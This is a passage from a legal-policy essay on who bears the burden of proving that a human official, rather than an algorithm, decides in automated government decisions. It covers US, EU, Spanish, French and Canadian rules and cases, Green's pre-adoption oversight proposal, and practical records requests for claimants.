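The remaining rule is the standard of proof, which sets how strong the evidence has to be. In most civil cases, a party only has to show that its account is more likely than not to be true. A stricter standard, such as "clear evidence", makes the burden of persuasion harder to meet.

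The rule on who must produce evidence and the rule on who loses if that evidence is unclear can favour different parties. A court could make the agency hand over its logs and still rule against the claimant if the logs are ambiguous.

### The case for making the agency prove it

The most practical argument for putting the burden of proof on the agency is that it has the evidence. It holds the logs, rotas and manuals, while the claimant has one letter. The agency can also run a blind test, which takes the team two days. A claimant can't run one, because only the agency can remove the flags from the files.

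The agency also chose the system. If the log records only "confirmed", that is because the agency bought or built it that way. Making the claimant prove what happened would reward the agency for keeping poor records.

Agencies also benefit from labelling a system as assistive. Froude (2026), in *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, criticises the US Department of Homeland Security for avoiding a high-risk classification for AI tools by arguing that a human reviews the output. The piece is an opinion article, and Froude works for Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group. But it is reasonable to expect anyone who claims an exemption to show that they qualify for it.

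The most fundamental argument is that public power needs justification. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, accept that a decision-maker who already holds legitimate power needn't justify it again. But they argue that automation can create a new relation of power, because outside experts start making policy choices or because officials decide in a substantially different way. The welfare statute gives officers the power to suspend payments. If officers no longer use that power, the people who built the model and set its threshold have acquired a power the statute never gave them.

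The agency can reasonably answer the practical argument by saying that holding the logs is a reason to make it produce them, but not to rule against it when they are ambiguous. Testing is also difficult for some agencies. A small council that handles 40 cases a year would have to use a whole year's files, and the margin of error would still be about 14 percentage points.

### The case for making the challenger prove it

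US courts start from a presumption of regularity. They ordinarily trust an agency's account of how it reached a decision, what record it relied on and why, according to Kranz (2025), in *When Government Gets It Right*. A challenger has generally needed clear evidence to overcome this presumption, according to Just Security's *U.S. Supreme Court’s Rejection of the “Presumption of Regularity”*.

The presumption would apply in the welfare case because an officer clicked "confirm". A court would presume that the officer was satisfied, as the statute requires, that the claimant had broken a condition.

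A related rule makes the presumption hard to rebut. In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court said that lawyers should not have questioned the Secretary of Agriculture about how he reached a decision on livestock market rates. It assumed that such officials are "men of conscience and intellectual discipline", a line that Democracy Docket's *The Courts Must Stop Presuming Donald Trump is a Regular President* quotes critically. Courts make a narrow exception if the challenger first makes a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, according to Just Security's *What the Presumption of Regularity's Erosion Means for Challenges to Executive Action*.

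There are sensible reasons for these rules. Anyone can allege rubber-stamping, and answering the allegation takes time. When the welfare agency had five officials, they upheld 5,820 flags in a month. If one in 20 of those claimants had alleged rubber-stamping, and each allegation had taken an official half a day to answer, the team would have needed about 145 working days. It had only 100 in the month, and officials can't review suspensions while they are testifying.

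Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* that an IT official at the US Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts. An agency in that position would struggle to pay for studies of its reviewers, but it would also struggle to claim truthfully that they decide each case.

The presumption's main weakness is that it assumes the fact in dispute, which here is whether anybody made a decision at all. It works well when somebody clearly made a decision and the dispute is over whether they followed the rules. In 1936, in an earlier round of the *Morgan* litigation, the Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the decision-maker must consider the evidence. Together, the two rulings entitle people to have an official consider their evidence but usually stop them from asking the official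 whether that happened.

Blind samples and planted mistakes partly avoid this problem, because nobody has to tell a court what they were thinking. But they test the office as a whole, so they can't show whether an official read a particular claimant's file.

Questioning the people involved can reveal how an algorithm was used when the official documents don't. In April 2025, the National Endowment for the Humanities ended grants worth over $100 million in notices signed by its chairperson. Staff of DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, admitted in depositions that they had used ChatGPT to find grants related to diversity, equity and inclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Mass Termination of Humanities Grants Deemed Unlawful, Enjoined*. They acknowledged that they hadn't examined the applications, CBS News reported. The signed notices alone would have suggested an ordinary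 decision by the head of the agency. The judge ruled against the government in May 2026 because the terminations were unconstitutional and DOGE lacked the authority to make them, so the case doesn't establish a rule about rubber-stamping.

American judges have also become less trusting of the government. Just Security's *The “Presumption of Regularity” in Trump Administration Litigation* (2025) first counted over 35 cases in which courts distrusted the government's information, and had identified 90 by March 2026. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a case about the removal of a Federal Reserve governor, the Supreme Court repeated an earlier warning that courts needn't be more gullible than ordinary people when they review the government's reasons.

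This probably helps a welfare claimant only a little. Most of these disputes are about whether the government gave false or misleading reasons, but an official who approves a system's recommendation too quickly hasn't lied. The courts' distrust also concerns one administration, and a later one might regain their trust.

### What the vendor can prove

The company that supplied the model knows things the agency may not, such as what data the model was trained on and which kinds of claim it gets wrong. The company could reasonably be required to provide that evidence. But it doesn't know how long officials spend on each file or whether their manager discourages overrides, so it can't prove that they exercise judgment.

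Sometimes the vendor can't explain the model either. In 2016, Arkansas replaced nurses' assessments of how much home care disabled people needed with an algorithm. It cut an amputee's care because the person had no "foot problems". *The Automated Administrative State* (Calo and Citron, 2021) reports that when the case reached federal court, agency officials admitted they didn't know how the system worked, and its developers and vendors were unable or unwilling to explain it. Calo and Citron point out that legislatures give agencies power, and courts defer to them, largely because of their expertise. An agency that doesn't understand its own system therefore has a weaker claim to a court's deference.

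If the agency and vendor shared responsibility, each could blame the other, and a claimant could lose without learning which was at fault. It seems better for the agency to answer to the claimant and to require the vendor's help by contract. Coglianese and Lai (2022), in *Assessing Automated Administration*, similarly advise agencies to make sure their contracts let them see and disclose enough about the algorithm, its data and its validation results.

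### Splitting the burden

Under a split burden, the person challenging a decision first shows that the system's output was used in it. The agency then has to show that an official exercised independent judgment. A new Colorado rule on hiring works much this way, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026).

This gives each party something it can realistically prove. The welfare claimant can point to the flag in the file, and the agency can produce its notes and test results. Somebody whose claim the model never flagged would fail at the first step, so the agency would not have to answer complaints unrelated to the model's flags.

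Agencies can object that the first step filters out very little in an office like this one. All 6,000 suspensions a month begin with a flag, so the agency would have to defend its review in any appeal. A good classification record makes this much less work. The agency could reuse the same test results until a change in the office made them outdated, adding only a short note about the particular file in each appeal.

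The first step is harder for people who don't know that an algorithm exists. Asylum claimants in Britain can hardly point to an AI summary if the Home Office doesn't tell them it made one. Splitting the burden therefore requires agencies to tell people when they have used an algorithm's output in their case.

It also leaves open who must persuade the judge when the evidence is close. An agency might produce test results showing that officials catch 60 of 100 planted mistakes, and a judge might be unable to decide whether that amounts to independent judgment. Some versions would leave the agency to persuade the judge, while others would return that burden to the claimant once the agency had produced credible evidence. The choice between them would change who wins only in close cases.

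### Green's case for evidence before adoption

Appeals happen when the system is already in use. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, wants agencies to prove their case earlier. Of the 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight that Green surveyed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 stress human discretion and 7 call for "meaningful" human input.

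Green argues that all three approaches rely on abilities people often lack. An agency can escape a restriction on "solely" automated decisions by adding a nominal reviewer. Giving the reviewer real discretion doesn't reliably help, because people are bad at telling which outputs are wrong. Police in London, for example, thought a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. In several US jurisdictions, judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and some treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score.

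Calling for "meaningful" oversight doesn't solve this either. Training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it. People who see a risk score also tend to give risk more weight than other considerations, often without noticing.

The way agencies use algorithms makes these failures likely. They usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. Judging whether a prediction is good can be harder than making one. This problem gets worse as models improve, because the remaining mistakes become rarer and probably harder to spot.

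Green's other main objection is that human oversight policies make bad systems look safe and shift the blame for their errors. After Detroit police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the three companies behind the system blamed the people using it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Managers can therefore take credit for an algorithm's accuracy while blaming their staff for its errors.

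*State v. Loomis* illustrates a contradiction in these policies. The Wisconsin court hoped that risk scores would improve sentencing but said they must not determine sentences. Green replies that a score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, and that there is no reason to use a score that changes none.

Green proposes that agencies justify a system in two stages before using it for high-stakes decisions. In the first, the agency writes a report explaining why the decision should involve an algorithm. Some uses would be prohibited no matter how accurate the algorithm is. For the rest, whether to use an algorithm depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. Green judges trustworthiness by rigorous testing, transparency and the stakes.

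| | The decision needs little discretion | The decision needs much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides alone or nearly alone | People decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them |
| **Untrustworthy algorithm** | People decide alone unless research shows that the algorithm helps them | People decide alone |

If people and the algorithm will work together, the agency also needs evidence that the combination works. Green suggests testing it in laboratory experiments, first with ordinary people and then with practitioners, and monitoring it once the system is in use.

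In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency can't use the system without approval. Green models this stage on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to get the council's approval before using surveillance technology.

Green argues that people should assume human oversight is "likely to be ineffective, unless proven otherwise", and that agencies should have to prove otherwise. This assumption may be too strong. Green acknowledges that call workers in Pittsburgh overrode many wrong scores, and studies of different offices have found that staff defer to algorithms to very different degrees. The evidence is a better reason to be unsure whether review works in an untested office than to predict that it will fail. That uncertainty may still be a good enough reason to make the agency test its review.

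Green also asks for more than proof that a system only assists, so an agency could provide that proof and still have no good case for using the system. Judges who overrule a risk score to detain more people are using their own judgment, so the tool is augmentative. But their oversight would fail Green's test because it makes the outcomes worse.

Public approval is the less convincing part of the proposal. Haim (2024) argues in *The Administrative State and Artificial Intelligence* that legislatures and courts lack the capacity and insight to review agencies' algorithms well, and that agencies' internal rules and quality checks often achieve more. A city council might approve a well-written report about a bad system. But internal checks depend on managers who may not want to find a problem, so Haim's argument is a better reason to improve the tests than to keep them inside the agency.

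### Comparing the algorithm with people

Coglianese and Lai start from the failings of human officials, who tire, forget, favour evidence that confirms what they already believe and show racial bias. US disability benefit decisions, for example, differ markedly depending on which official makes them. An algorithm should therefore be judged by whether it does better than the people it would replace or help, and it needn't be perfect. By one estimate that Coglianese and Lai cite, using machine learning in bail decisions could cut jailing by up to 42% without any rise in crime.

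Delay is a serious objection to placing a heavy burden of proof on agencies. If a better system waits two years for experiments and a council vote, people suffer two more years of human mistakes. Green answers that an agency that rejects an algorithm can still reform itself in other ways. This is true, but the agency may not do so.

Coglianese and Lai still argue that before automating a task, an agency should check that it has the money and expertise, a precisely defined goal, enough data, and data that represent the people being judged. It should then assess whether automation would improve on current practice for the task, for the people directly affected and for society. They recommend publishing validation data and sometimes running the algorithm alongside human decision-makers for a while. In The Regulatory Review's *Digital Versus Human Algorithms* (2022), they repeat that officials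 need to validate these systems.

A trial run like that could double as a blind test, as long as the officials didn't see the model's output.

Coglianese and Lai say agencies will need more justification when the stakes are high and when automation displaces more human judgment. In their view, an algorithm that only provides an input should attract less controversy than one that sets a default or makes the final decision. But the agency and the claimant disagree about which of these roles the algorithm plays. If the agency's own description settles the question, the agency can reduce the justification it needs by calling its model an input.

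Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, questions the preference for a human in the loop. Lawmakers tend to demand human involvement most strongly where the stakes are highest, but Lobel thinks automation could often do the most good in those cases. Many bills restrict AI, but Lobel finds almost none that require automation where it has proved safer or more consistent. Lobel calls this a double standard and wants people to have a right to demand AI where it outperforms humans, and institutions to have a duty to use it.

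In one of Lobel's examples, aircraft may fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically if their instruments are accurate enough and they are on autopilot. The rules require automation here because the margin for error is small.

Part of the resistance may be irrational. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe 2024) describes a tendency to prefer human decision-makers even though algorithms generally perform better. But the accuracy of a benefits decision is harder to measure than altitude, because people can disagree about whether a claimant had a good excuse. Solove and Matsumi (2024) accept that algorithms may improve outcomes but argue that enthusiasts overlook what is lost when machines replace people. They also warn that combining human and machine decision-making can shift attention to what the machine measures and away from the moral issues.

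Green and Lobel both doubt that adding a human makes a decision safer, but Green concludes that agencies must prove that the human helps, while Lobel concludes that the law should sometimes remove the human. On either view, having a human reviewer shouldn't by itself count in an agency's favor.

Lobel's argument also suggests that an agency with an accurate model could admit that the model is substitutive and, where the law allows, provide the safeguards that such a system requires. The agency would then have to show that the model works well, but would no longer have to prove anything about what its officials were thinking.

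### Setting the default by the cost of mistakes

When nobody has tested a system, a simple calculation can help choose the default. Let *p* be the chance that the system is substitutive. Let *L*₁ be the cost of wrongly calling it augmentative, and *L*₂ the cost of wrongly calling it substitutive. Calling it augmentative then has an expected cost of *pL*₁, and calling it substitutive has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*L*₂. The second is smaller when

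*p* > *L*₂ / (*L*₁ + *L*₂).

Suppose the safeguards for a substitutive system would cost the welfare agency £30,000 a month and get 270 wrongly suspended claimants their money back a month sooner. If each lost month does £1,000 of harm, leaving the safeguards out when claimants need them does £270,000 of harm. In units of £30,000, *L*₁ = 9 and *L*₂ = 1, so the threshold is 1/10. The agency should treat the model as substitutive if there is more than a 10% chance that it is.

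This threshold also sets the standard of proof. To keep the augmentative label, the agency has to show that the label is at least 90% likely to be right. The ordinary civil standard, more likely than not, makes sense only if wrongly applying the label does as much harm as wrongly denying it.

Passing the four tests can lower *p*. In the earlier illustration of 100 augmentative and 100 substitutive systems, *p* is 50% before any tests. Passing the formal test lowers it only to about 44%. Passing the informational and procedural tests as well lowers it to about 16%, and passing all four lowers it to about 2%. The evidence an agency needs then depends on the stakes.

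| Decision | *L*₁ | *L*₂ | Threshold | Tests the system must pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a welfare payment | 9 | 1 | 10% | All four |
| Refusing a home repair grant | 4 | 1 | 20% | Formal, informational and procedural |
| Sorting a queue that staff clear the same day | 1 | 4 | 80% | None |

The answer also depends on the share of government systems assumed to be substitutive before testing. If it were only one in five, passing the first three tests would lower *p* to about 5%, and the welfare agency could keep its label without an empirical test. Nobody has a reliable figure for this share, so an agency and a claimant could use the same formula and reach opposite answers. They could also disagree about *L*₁, which shrinks if few claimants use the safeguards.

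The formula doesn't determine who should pay for evidence. If *p* is 5%, the agency keeps the augmentative label, but the expected cost to claimants is still 5% of £270,000, or £13,500 a month. If two days of blind testing by 20 officials costs £8,000, the test may well be worth running. But the agency has little reason to run it, since it already has the label it wants, and no single claimant would spend £8,000 on it, even with access to the files.

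If *p* were 50%, the default would go against the agency. The agency would then expect to waste £15,000 a month on unnecessary safeguards, so it would have a reason to pay for the test. Agencies therefore tend to produce evidence when the default is against them, but when it is in their favour, getting that evidence may require a separate duty to test, or a regulator with the money and access to run the test.

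## Where current rules put the burden

Few laws state explicitly who must prove that an official, and not an algorithm, makes a decision. Under most current rules, the agency or its supplier classifies the system first, and anyone who disagrees has to object. How much this favours the agency depends largely on what records it must keep and who can read them.

| Rule | Who classifies | The question | The record | If the rules aren't followed |
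|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | The system's provider | Does a listed system perform only a minor task? | A written assessment and an entry in an EU database | Corrections, and sometimes a fine |
| GDPR | The agency | Is the decision solely automated? | Whatever the agency needs to demonstrate compliance | An order from the regulator or a claim in court |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | The agency | Is the output "a principal basis" for a significant decision? | A written determination | The agency has to stop using the system |
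| Canada's directive | The department | How serious is the system's impact? | A published impact assessment | Mostly consequences inside government |
| French law | The agency | Did an algorithm make all or part of the decision? | A notice on the decision itself | The decision is void if it was fully automated |

The welfare agency's untested team of 20 officials is a hard case for all of these rules.

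### The EU's exemption for minor tasks

Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that normally count as high-risk, including evaluating whether people qualify for essential public benefits. Agencies may use a high-risk system if it meets requirements such as accuracy and human oversight. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, decides whether its product is high-risk.

Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, for instance because it doesn't materially influence decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026) quotes. At a welfare agency, software might meet them by:

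- performing a narrow procedural task, such as copying figures from scanned payslips into a table
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished, such as the wording of an official's letter
- detecting patterns in past decisions, such as one official lifting far fewer suspensions than the others, as long as it isn't meant to replace or influence those decisions without proper human review
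- preparing for an assessment, for example by translating a claimant's letter.

This exemption is much narrower than the augmentative label. If all 20 officials study every file and treat the model's score as one piece of evidence among several, the model is augmentative, but the exemption probably doesn't apply because the score still influences their decisions.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) are similarly strict. Human involvement can't take a system off the Annex III list, because it doesn't change what the system is for. It can help show that the system's task is procedural or preparatory, but a provider can't exempt a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement".

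The provider must be able to show that one of the conditions applies. Even then, the system can't be exempted if it profiles people, meaning it automatically processes their data to evaluate things like their finances or reliability. The welfare model scores claims using income data, so its provider almost certainly couldn't exempt it, no matter how many officials the agency employed.

The draft also closes some loopholes. A company can't avoid the rules by splitting a scoring tool into harmless-looking modules if their combined output materially influences decisions about individuals. It also can't rely on terms of service that exclude benefit decisions if its sales material promotes the tool for them. An agency that buys a general document-sorting tool and uses it to flag claims for suspension could take on the provider's duties, because it has changed the tool's purpose.

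Before putting an exempted system on the market, the provider must document its assessment and register the system. The Commission proposed dropping the registration, but Parliament and the Council kept it with simplified content, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). National market surveillance authorities supervise these classifications and can order corrections or fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules. A claimant can complain to them, but a supplier's misclassification of its software doesn't cancel a suspension under the Act.

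The provider formally has the burden of proof, but it needs nobody's approval, so its classification stands until an authority decides to examine it. For a claimant, this works much like a presumption in the provider's favour. The written assessment is still valuable because the provider has to commit to a position before any dispute begins and can't easily change it afterwards.

None of this helps a claimant yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Omnibus came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Many public bodies may have longer for systems they already use, since the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 gave 2 August 2030 as the deadline for systems intended for public authorities.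 The final guidelines were due by the end of 2026, according to EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026). They won't be binding, because only the CJEU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The duty to demonstrate compliance

The GDPR already puts a more general duty on the agency. Under Article 5(2), whoever controls the processing of personal data must comply with the regulation's principles and be able to demonstrate compliance. If the welfare agency says that Article 22's limits on solely automated decisions don't apply because its officials decide, it should have evidence of what those officials do.

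This looks like a burden of production. It is less clear who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. In the dispute over AMAS, the Austrian employment service's algorithm, nobody knew how counsellors would use the scores. The data protection authority held that uncertainty against the employment service, while the Federal Administrative Court resolved it in the service's favour.

### BOSCO and the burden of justifying secrecy

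A Spanish case concerned a different burden, that of justifying secrecy about the software BOSCO. It checks whether people qualify for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable consumers. The Spanish Supreme Court's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) explains that an electricity company enters the applicant's details and BOSCO returns a green or red flag without reasons. The company must follow the result and pass it on to the applicant.

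Civio, a nonprofit that monitors public institutions, said BOSCO wrongly refused some widows and required large families to give a form of consent that the rules didn't mention. It asked the government for information about the software, including the source code. In 2019, Spain's transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results but not to the code. Two courts upheld the refusal before the Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025.

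The government had defended BOSCO as a tool within a procedure that still ended in an ordinary administrative decision, which people could challenge. The Supreme Court found that the electricity companies could only consult and follow BOSCO's result, so BOSCO automatically determined who got the discount. Spain's data protection agency had reached a similar conclusion in November 2024, when it classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions under Article 22.

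The classification was easy because nobody at an electricity company could override a red flag, so the court didn't need an agreement rate or a blind test. The judgment is therefore a weak guide to classifying the welfare agency's system, because officials there can lift any suspension but might not use that power.

The harder question was whether the government could keep the code secret. The government first argued that the code was its intellectual property. The Supreme Court accepted that the state held the copyright but gave this little weight, since the state had built BOSCO to perform a public duty rather than to compete in a market. The government could also reduce the risk of misuse by attaching conditions to access, such as a ban on sharing the code.

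The other main argument was security. A government technical report warned that attackers could study the code, find unknown flaws and use them to reach other databases, exposing sensitive information such as whether an applicant was a victim of gender-based violence. Spain's National Cryptologic Centre added that disclosing source code makes any application's vulnerabilities more severe.

The government weakened its case by relying on a risk that every program shares. If that were enough to justify refusal, nobody could ever obtain the source code of a public system. Spanish transparency law allows a restriction only if it is justified and proportionate in the particular case, and the lower court hadn't weighed the interests. The Supreme Court added that outside scrutiny can reveal flaws early, and pointed out that Spain had published the code of its Covid-19 contact-tracing app.

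Boix Palop (2026), in *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos*, calls this a reversal of the burden of proof, because the state must now show specifically how disclosure would create a critical risk. That fairly describes the practical effect, but the Supreme Court's reasoning was a little different. It couldn't reopen the lower courts' factual finding that disclosure carried risks, so it accepted that finding. The government lost because a general risk didn't outweigh the public interest in seeing the code, not because it had failed to prove that the risk existed.

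Spanish lawyers disagree about how broadly the judgment applies. According to Boix Palop, Alejandro Huergo compares BOSCO to a calculator and thinks the ruling depends heavily on its facts, stressing that the requester was a respected nonprofit and that the state owned the software. Boix Palop replies that Spanish law lets anyone request public information without giving a reason. That seems to answer the point about the requester, but Huergo's point about ownership is stronger, because the court relied on public ownership when it discounted the copyright argument. A claimant seeking the code of a privately owned welfare model would have a harder case.

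### A notice with consequences in France

French law requires the agency to disclose the algorithm's role in a decision. Under Article L311-3-1 of the code governing relations between the public and the administration, when an agency bases an individual decision on algorithmic processing, the decision must include a notice saying so. The person affected can then ask for the rules behind the processing and its main features, including how much and in what way the algorithm contributed to the decision.

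If the welfare agency were in France, it would have to explain what the flag contributed to a particular suspension. That explanation is more useful to a claimant than a general description of the software, because the claimant could compare it with the log.

A fully automated decision is void if it lacks the notice. The same automatic sanction doesn't apply to partly automated decisions, so agencies have a reason to say that an official took part and to classify the decision as partly automated.

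The Défenseur des droits, France's public rights ombudsman, warned in a 2024 report that the human step in a partly automated decision is sometimes missing in practice. To have such a decision treated as void, a claimant would probably have to show a court that no official really took part. The lack of notice that an algorithm was used makes this harder, because the claimant may never learn there was one.

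### The American presumption and who judges it

In its April 2025 memorandum M-25-21, the White House Office of Management and Budget told federal agencies to treat AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. It also listed uses presumed to be high-impact, including some decisions about federal benefits. To rebut the presumption, an agency must document why a particular use doesn't meet the definition.

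For a high-impact system, an agency must test it before use, assess its impact, monitor it, and arrange human oversight and appeals. If the system can't meet the minimum requirements, the agency must stop using it unless it obtains a waiver.

The phrase "a principal basis" allows a decision to have more than one. An official who suspends a claim might say that the payslips were the real reason and the flag only prompted a closer look. The blind test of the original five officials would be good evidence against that explanation.

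Unlike the presumption of regularity, this presumption puts the burden on the agency. Its weakness is that the agency also decides whether it has met that burden. A budget office memorandum doesn't normally give a private person a right to sue, so a claimant who disagrees would need another legal basis for a challenge.

### Canadian visa software in court

Under Canada's directive, the department completes an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that assigns the system one of four impact levels. Classifying the system as augmentative or substitutive matters less here than under other rules, but it still matters at the two highest levels, where the directive requires a human to make the final decision. A department could meet that requirement on paper by having an official sign the system's decisions without reviewing them, which is the same weakness the formal test has.

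The directive doesn't specify who has to prove what in court. In *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023), an Iranian citizen challenged the refusal of a work permit, partly because the immigration department had used Chinook, software that helps officers process applications. The applicant questioned Chinook's reliability and argued that the department should explain how machine learning had replaced human input.

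The Federal Court found, on the evidence, that a visa officer had made the decision. The court said its job was to determine whether the decision was fair and reasonable, regardless of whether the department had used AI. To hold otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

In effect, the applicant had to prove that software had taken over the officer's role, and the formal record was enough to defeat the argument. The court's approach works well when the written reasons show how the officer reached the decision, but less well if software also helped write the reasons, because a judge could then find them reasonable without learning whether the officer had thought about the application.

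The court's emphasis on the result has some merit, because an applicant can win by showing that an officer's reasons ignore an important document, without proving anything about software. A welfare claimant whose letter explained a payslip could use the same argument, which would probably be quicker than disputing whether officials generally follow the model.

### How agencies describe human review

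Most of these rules rely on agencies or suppliers to describe their own systems accurately. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) examines how well the Canadian government does this by analysing all 409 systems in its first federal AI register, published in November 2025. The entries came from 42 organisations, although the government has more than 200 departments and agencies.

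About 86% of the systems are for government employees, so how staff use the output should matter for most entries. But the register rarely covers how departments train staff to interpret outputs and recognise failures. Nearly a quarter of the entries don't specify what data the system uses.

The border agency, for example, uses SSAName3 to flag high-risk travellers and goods. The system draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other in the register, yet its entry gives almost no information about how officers review its flags. Das and colleagues couldn't tell whether a flag serves as advice, automatically triggers screening, or works as an informal cue. A traveller couldn't tell from the entry what happens if an officer does nothing, which is the first thing a map of decision points needs to record.

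Another border agency entry, for a security screening tool, does make clear that humans make the final decisions. This is relevant to the formal test, but it doesn't show whether officers have time to disagree with the tool or how often they do.

Impact assessments could fill these gaps, but few are public. Das and colleagues cite research that found published government assessments for only about 12 of 303 automated tools (4%). Some of the other tools may not have needed an assessment, so this figure doesn't measure non-compliance. But an outsider who wants to check a department's classification will usually have no assessment to read.

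A visa applicant who searches the register for Chinook, the software at issue in *Haghshenas*, won't find it by name. It may be listed under another name, as Das and colleagues acknowledge. The immigration department has also maintained that Chinook doesn't use AI, which would explain its absence from an AI register.

The researchers read the register but didn't observe any offices, so a department whose entry is poor or omits human review may still have officers who check the algorithm's output carefully. The study shows that outsiders often can't check a classification, but it doesn't show how many classifications are wrong.

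Boix Palop goes further and calls the "mere support tool" defence a fiction that lets agencies escape strict controls. On this view, officials end up delegating decisions to a system they trust, much as a radiologist would never contradict an AI that had found a tumour. This is too strong as a general claim, since the call workers in Pittsburgh often overruled their tool, but the defence clearly failed in *BOSCO*.

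A register would be more useful if its entries included facts that an outsider could check. For the welfare agency's review step, the entry could read: "Payment stays stopped unless an official lifts the suspension. The review time is 30 minutes per file. The share of suspensions lifted by the current team is not yet known." This is shorter than many descriptions of a system's benefits, and it doesn't require the agency to choose a label. The EU's database could have the same gaps as Canada's register, since the Omnibus simplified what providers of exempted systems have to enter.

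### What a claimant can ask for

A claimant doesn't have to accept the agency's description. Data protection law can provide access to records about the claimant's own case, while freedom of information law is better suited to records about the office. These four requests cover most of what a claimant needs:

| Request | What it could show |
|---|---|
| The log for the claimant's own case | Whether the official opened the file, for how long, and what they recorded |
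| Staff manuals and training material | Whether staff must justify lifting a suspension but not confirming one |
| Monthly override figures | Whether officials ever depart from the output, and whether this changed when the team grew |
| Test results | Whether officials catch planted mistakes, and which kinds of claim the model gets wrong |

The GDPR also entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision. But if the dispute is about whether the decision was solely automated, the agency can refuse to give this information by saying that an official decided. Claimants can avoid this problem by requesting their own personal data, since that right applies however the decision was made.

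It makes sense to ask for the less sensitive documents first. Civio won access to BOSCO's technical specification and test results in 2019, more than six years before it won the dispute over the source code. For a system like the welfare model, the code may not be worth a long dispute, because it would show how the model produces a flag but not what an official does with it.

A narrowly worded request is harder to refuse. The agency could easily reject a request for "all documents about the algorithm" on grounds of cost, but "the number of flags and lifted suspensions in each month of 2026" is only two columns of figures, which it probably already has. The claimant could also ask for the figures for each official, with names removed, because an overall rate can hide large differences between officials.

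An agency might reply that it holds no override figures or test results. That reply doesn't prove that the model is substitutive, but the claimant can use it in an appeal to show that the agency has never checked its claim that officials exercise independent judgment. If the agency bears the burden of production, the reply could be enough for the claimant to win on this issue, but under the approach in *Haghshenas*, the claimant would still need evidence that the official didn't decide.

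The evidence may no longer exist by the time a claimant asks for it. Agencies delete old logs, sometimes because data protection law requires it, and the AMAS records were gone years before the court case ended. A claimant should therefore request the log as soon as the suspension letter arrives and ask the agency in writing to keep it until the appeal is over.
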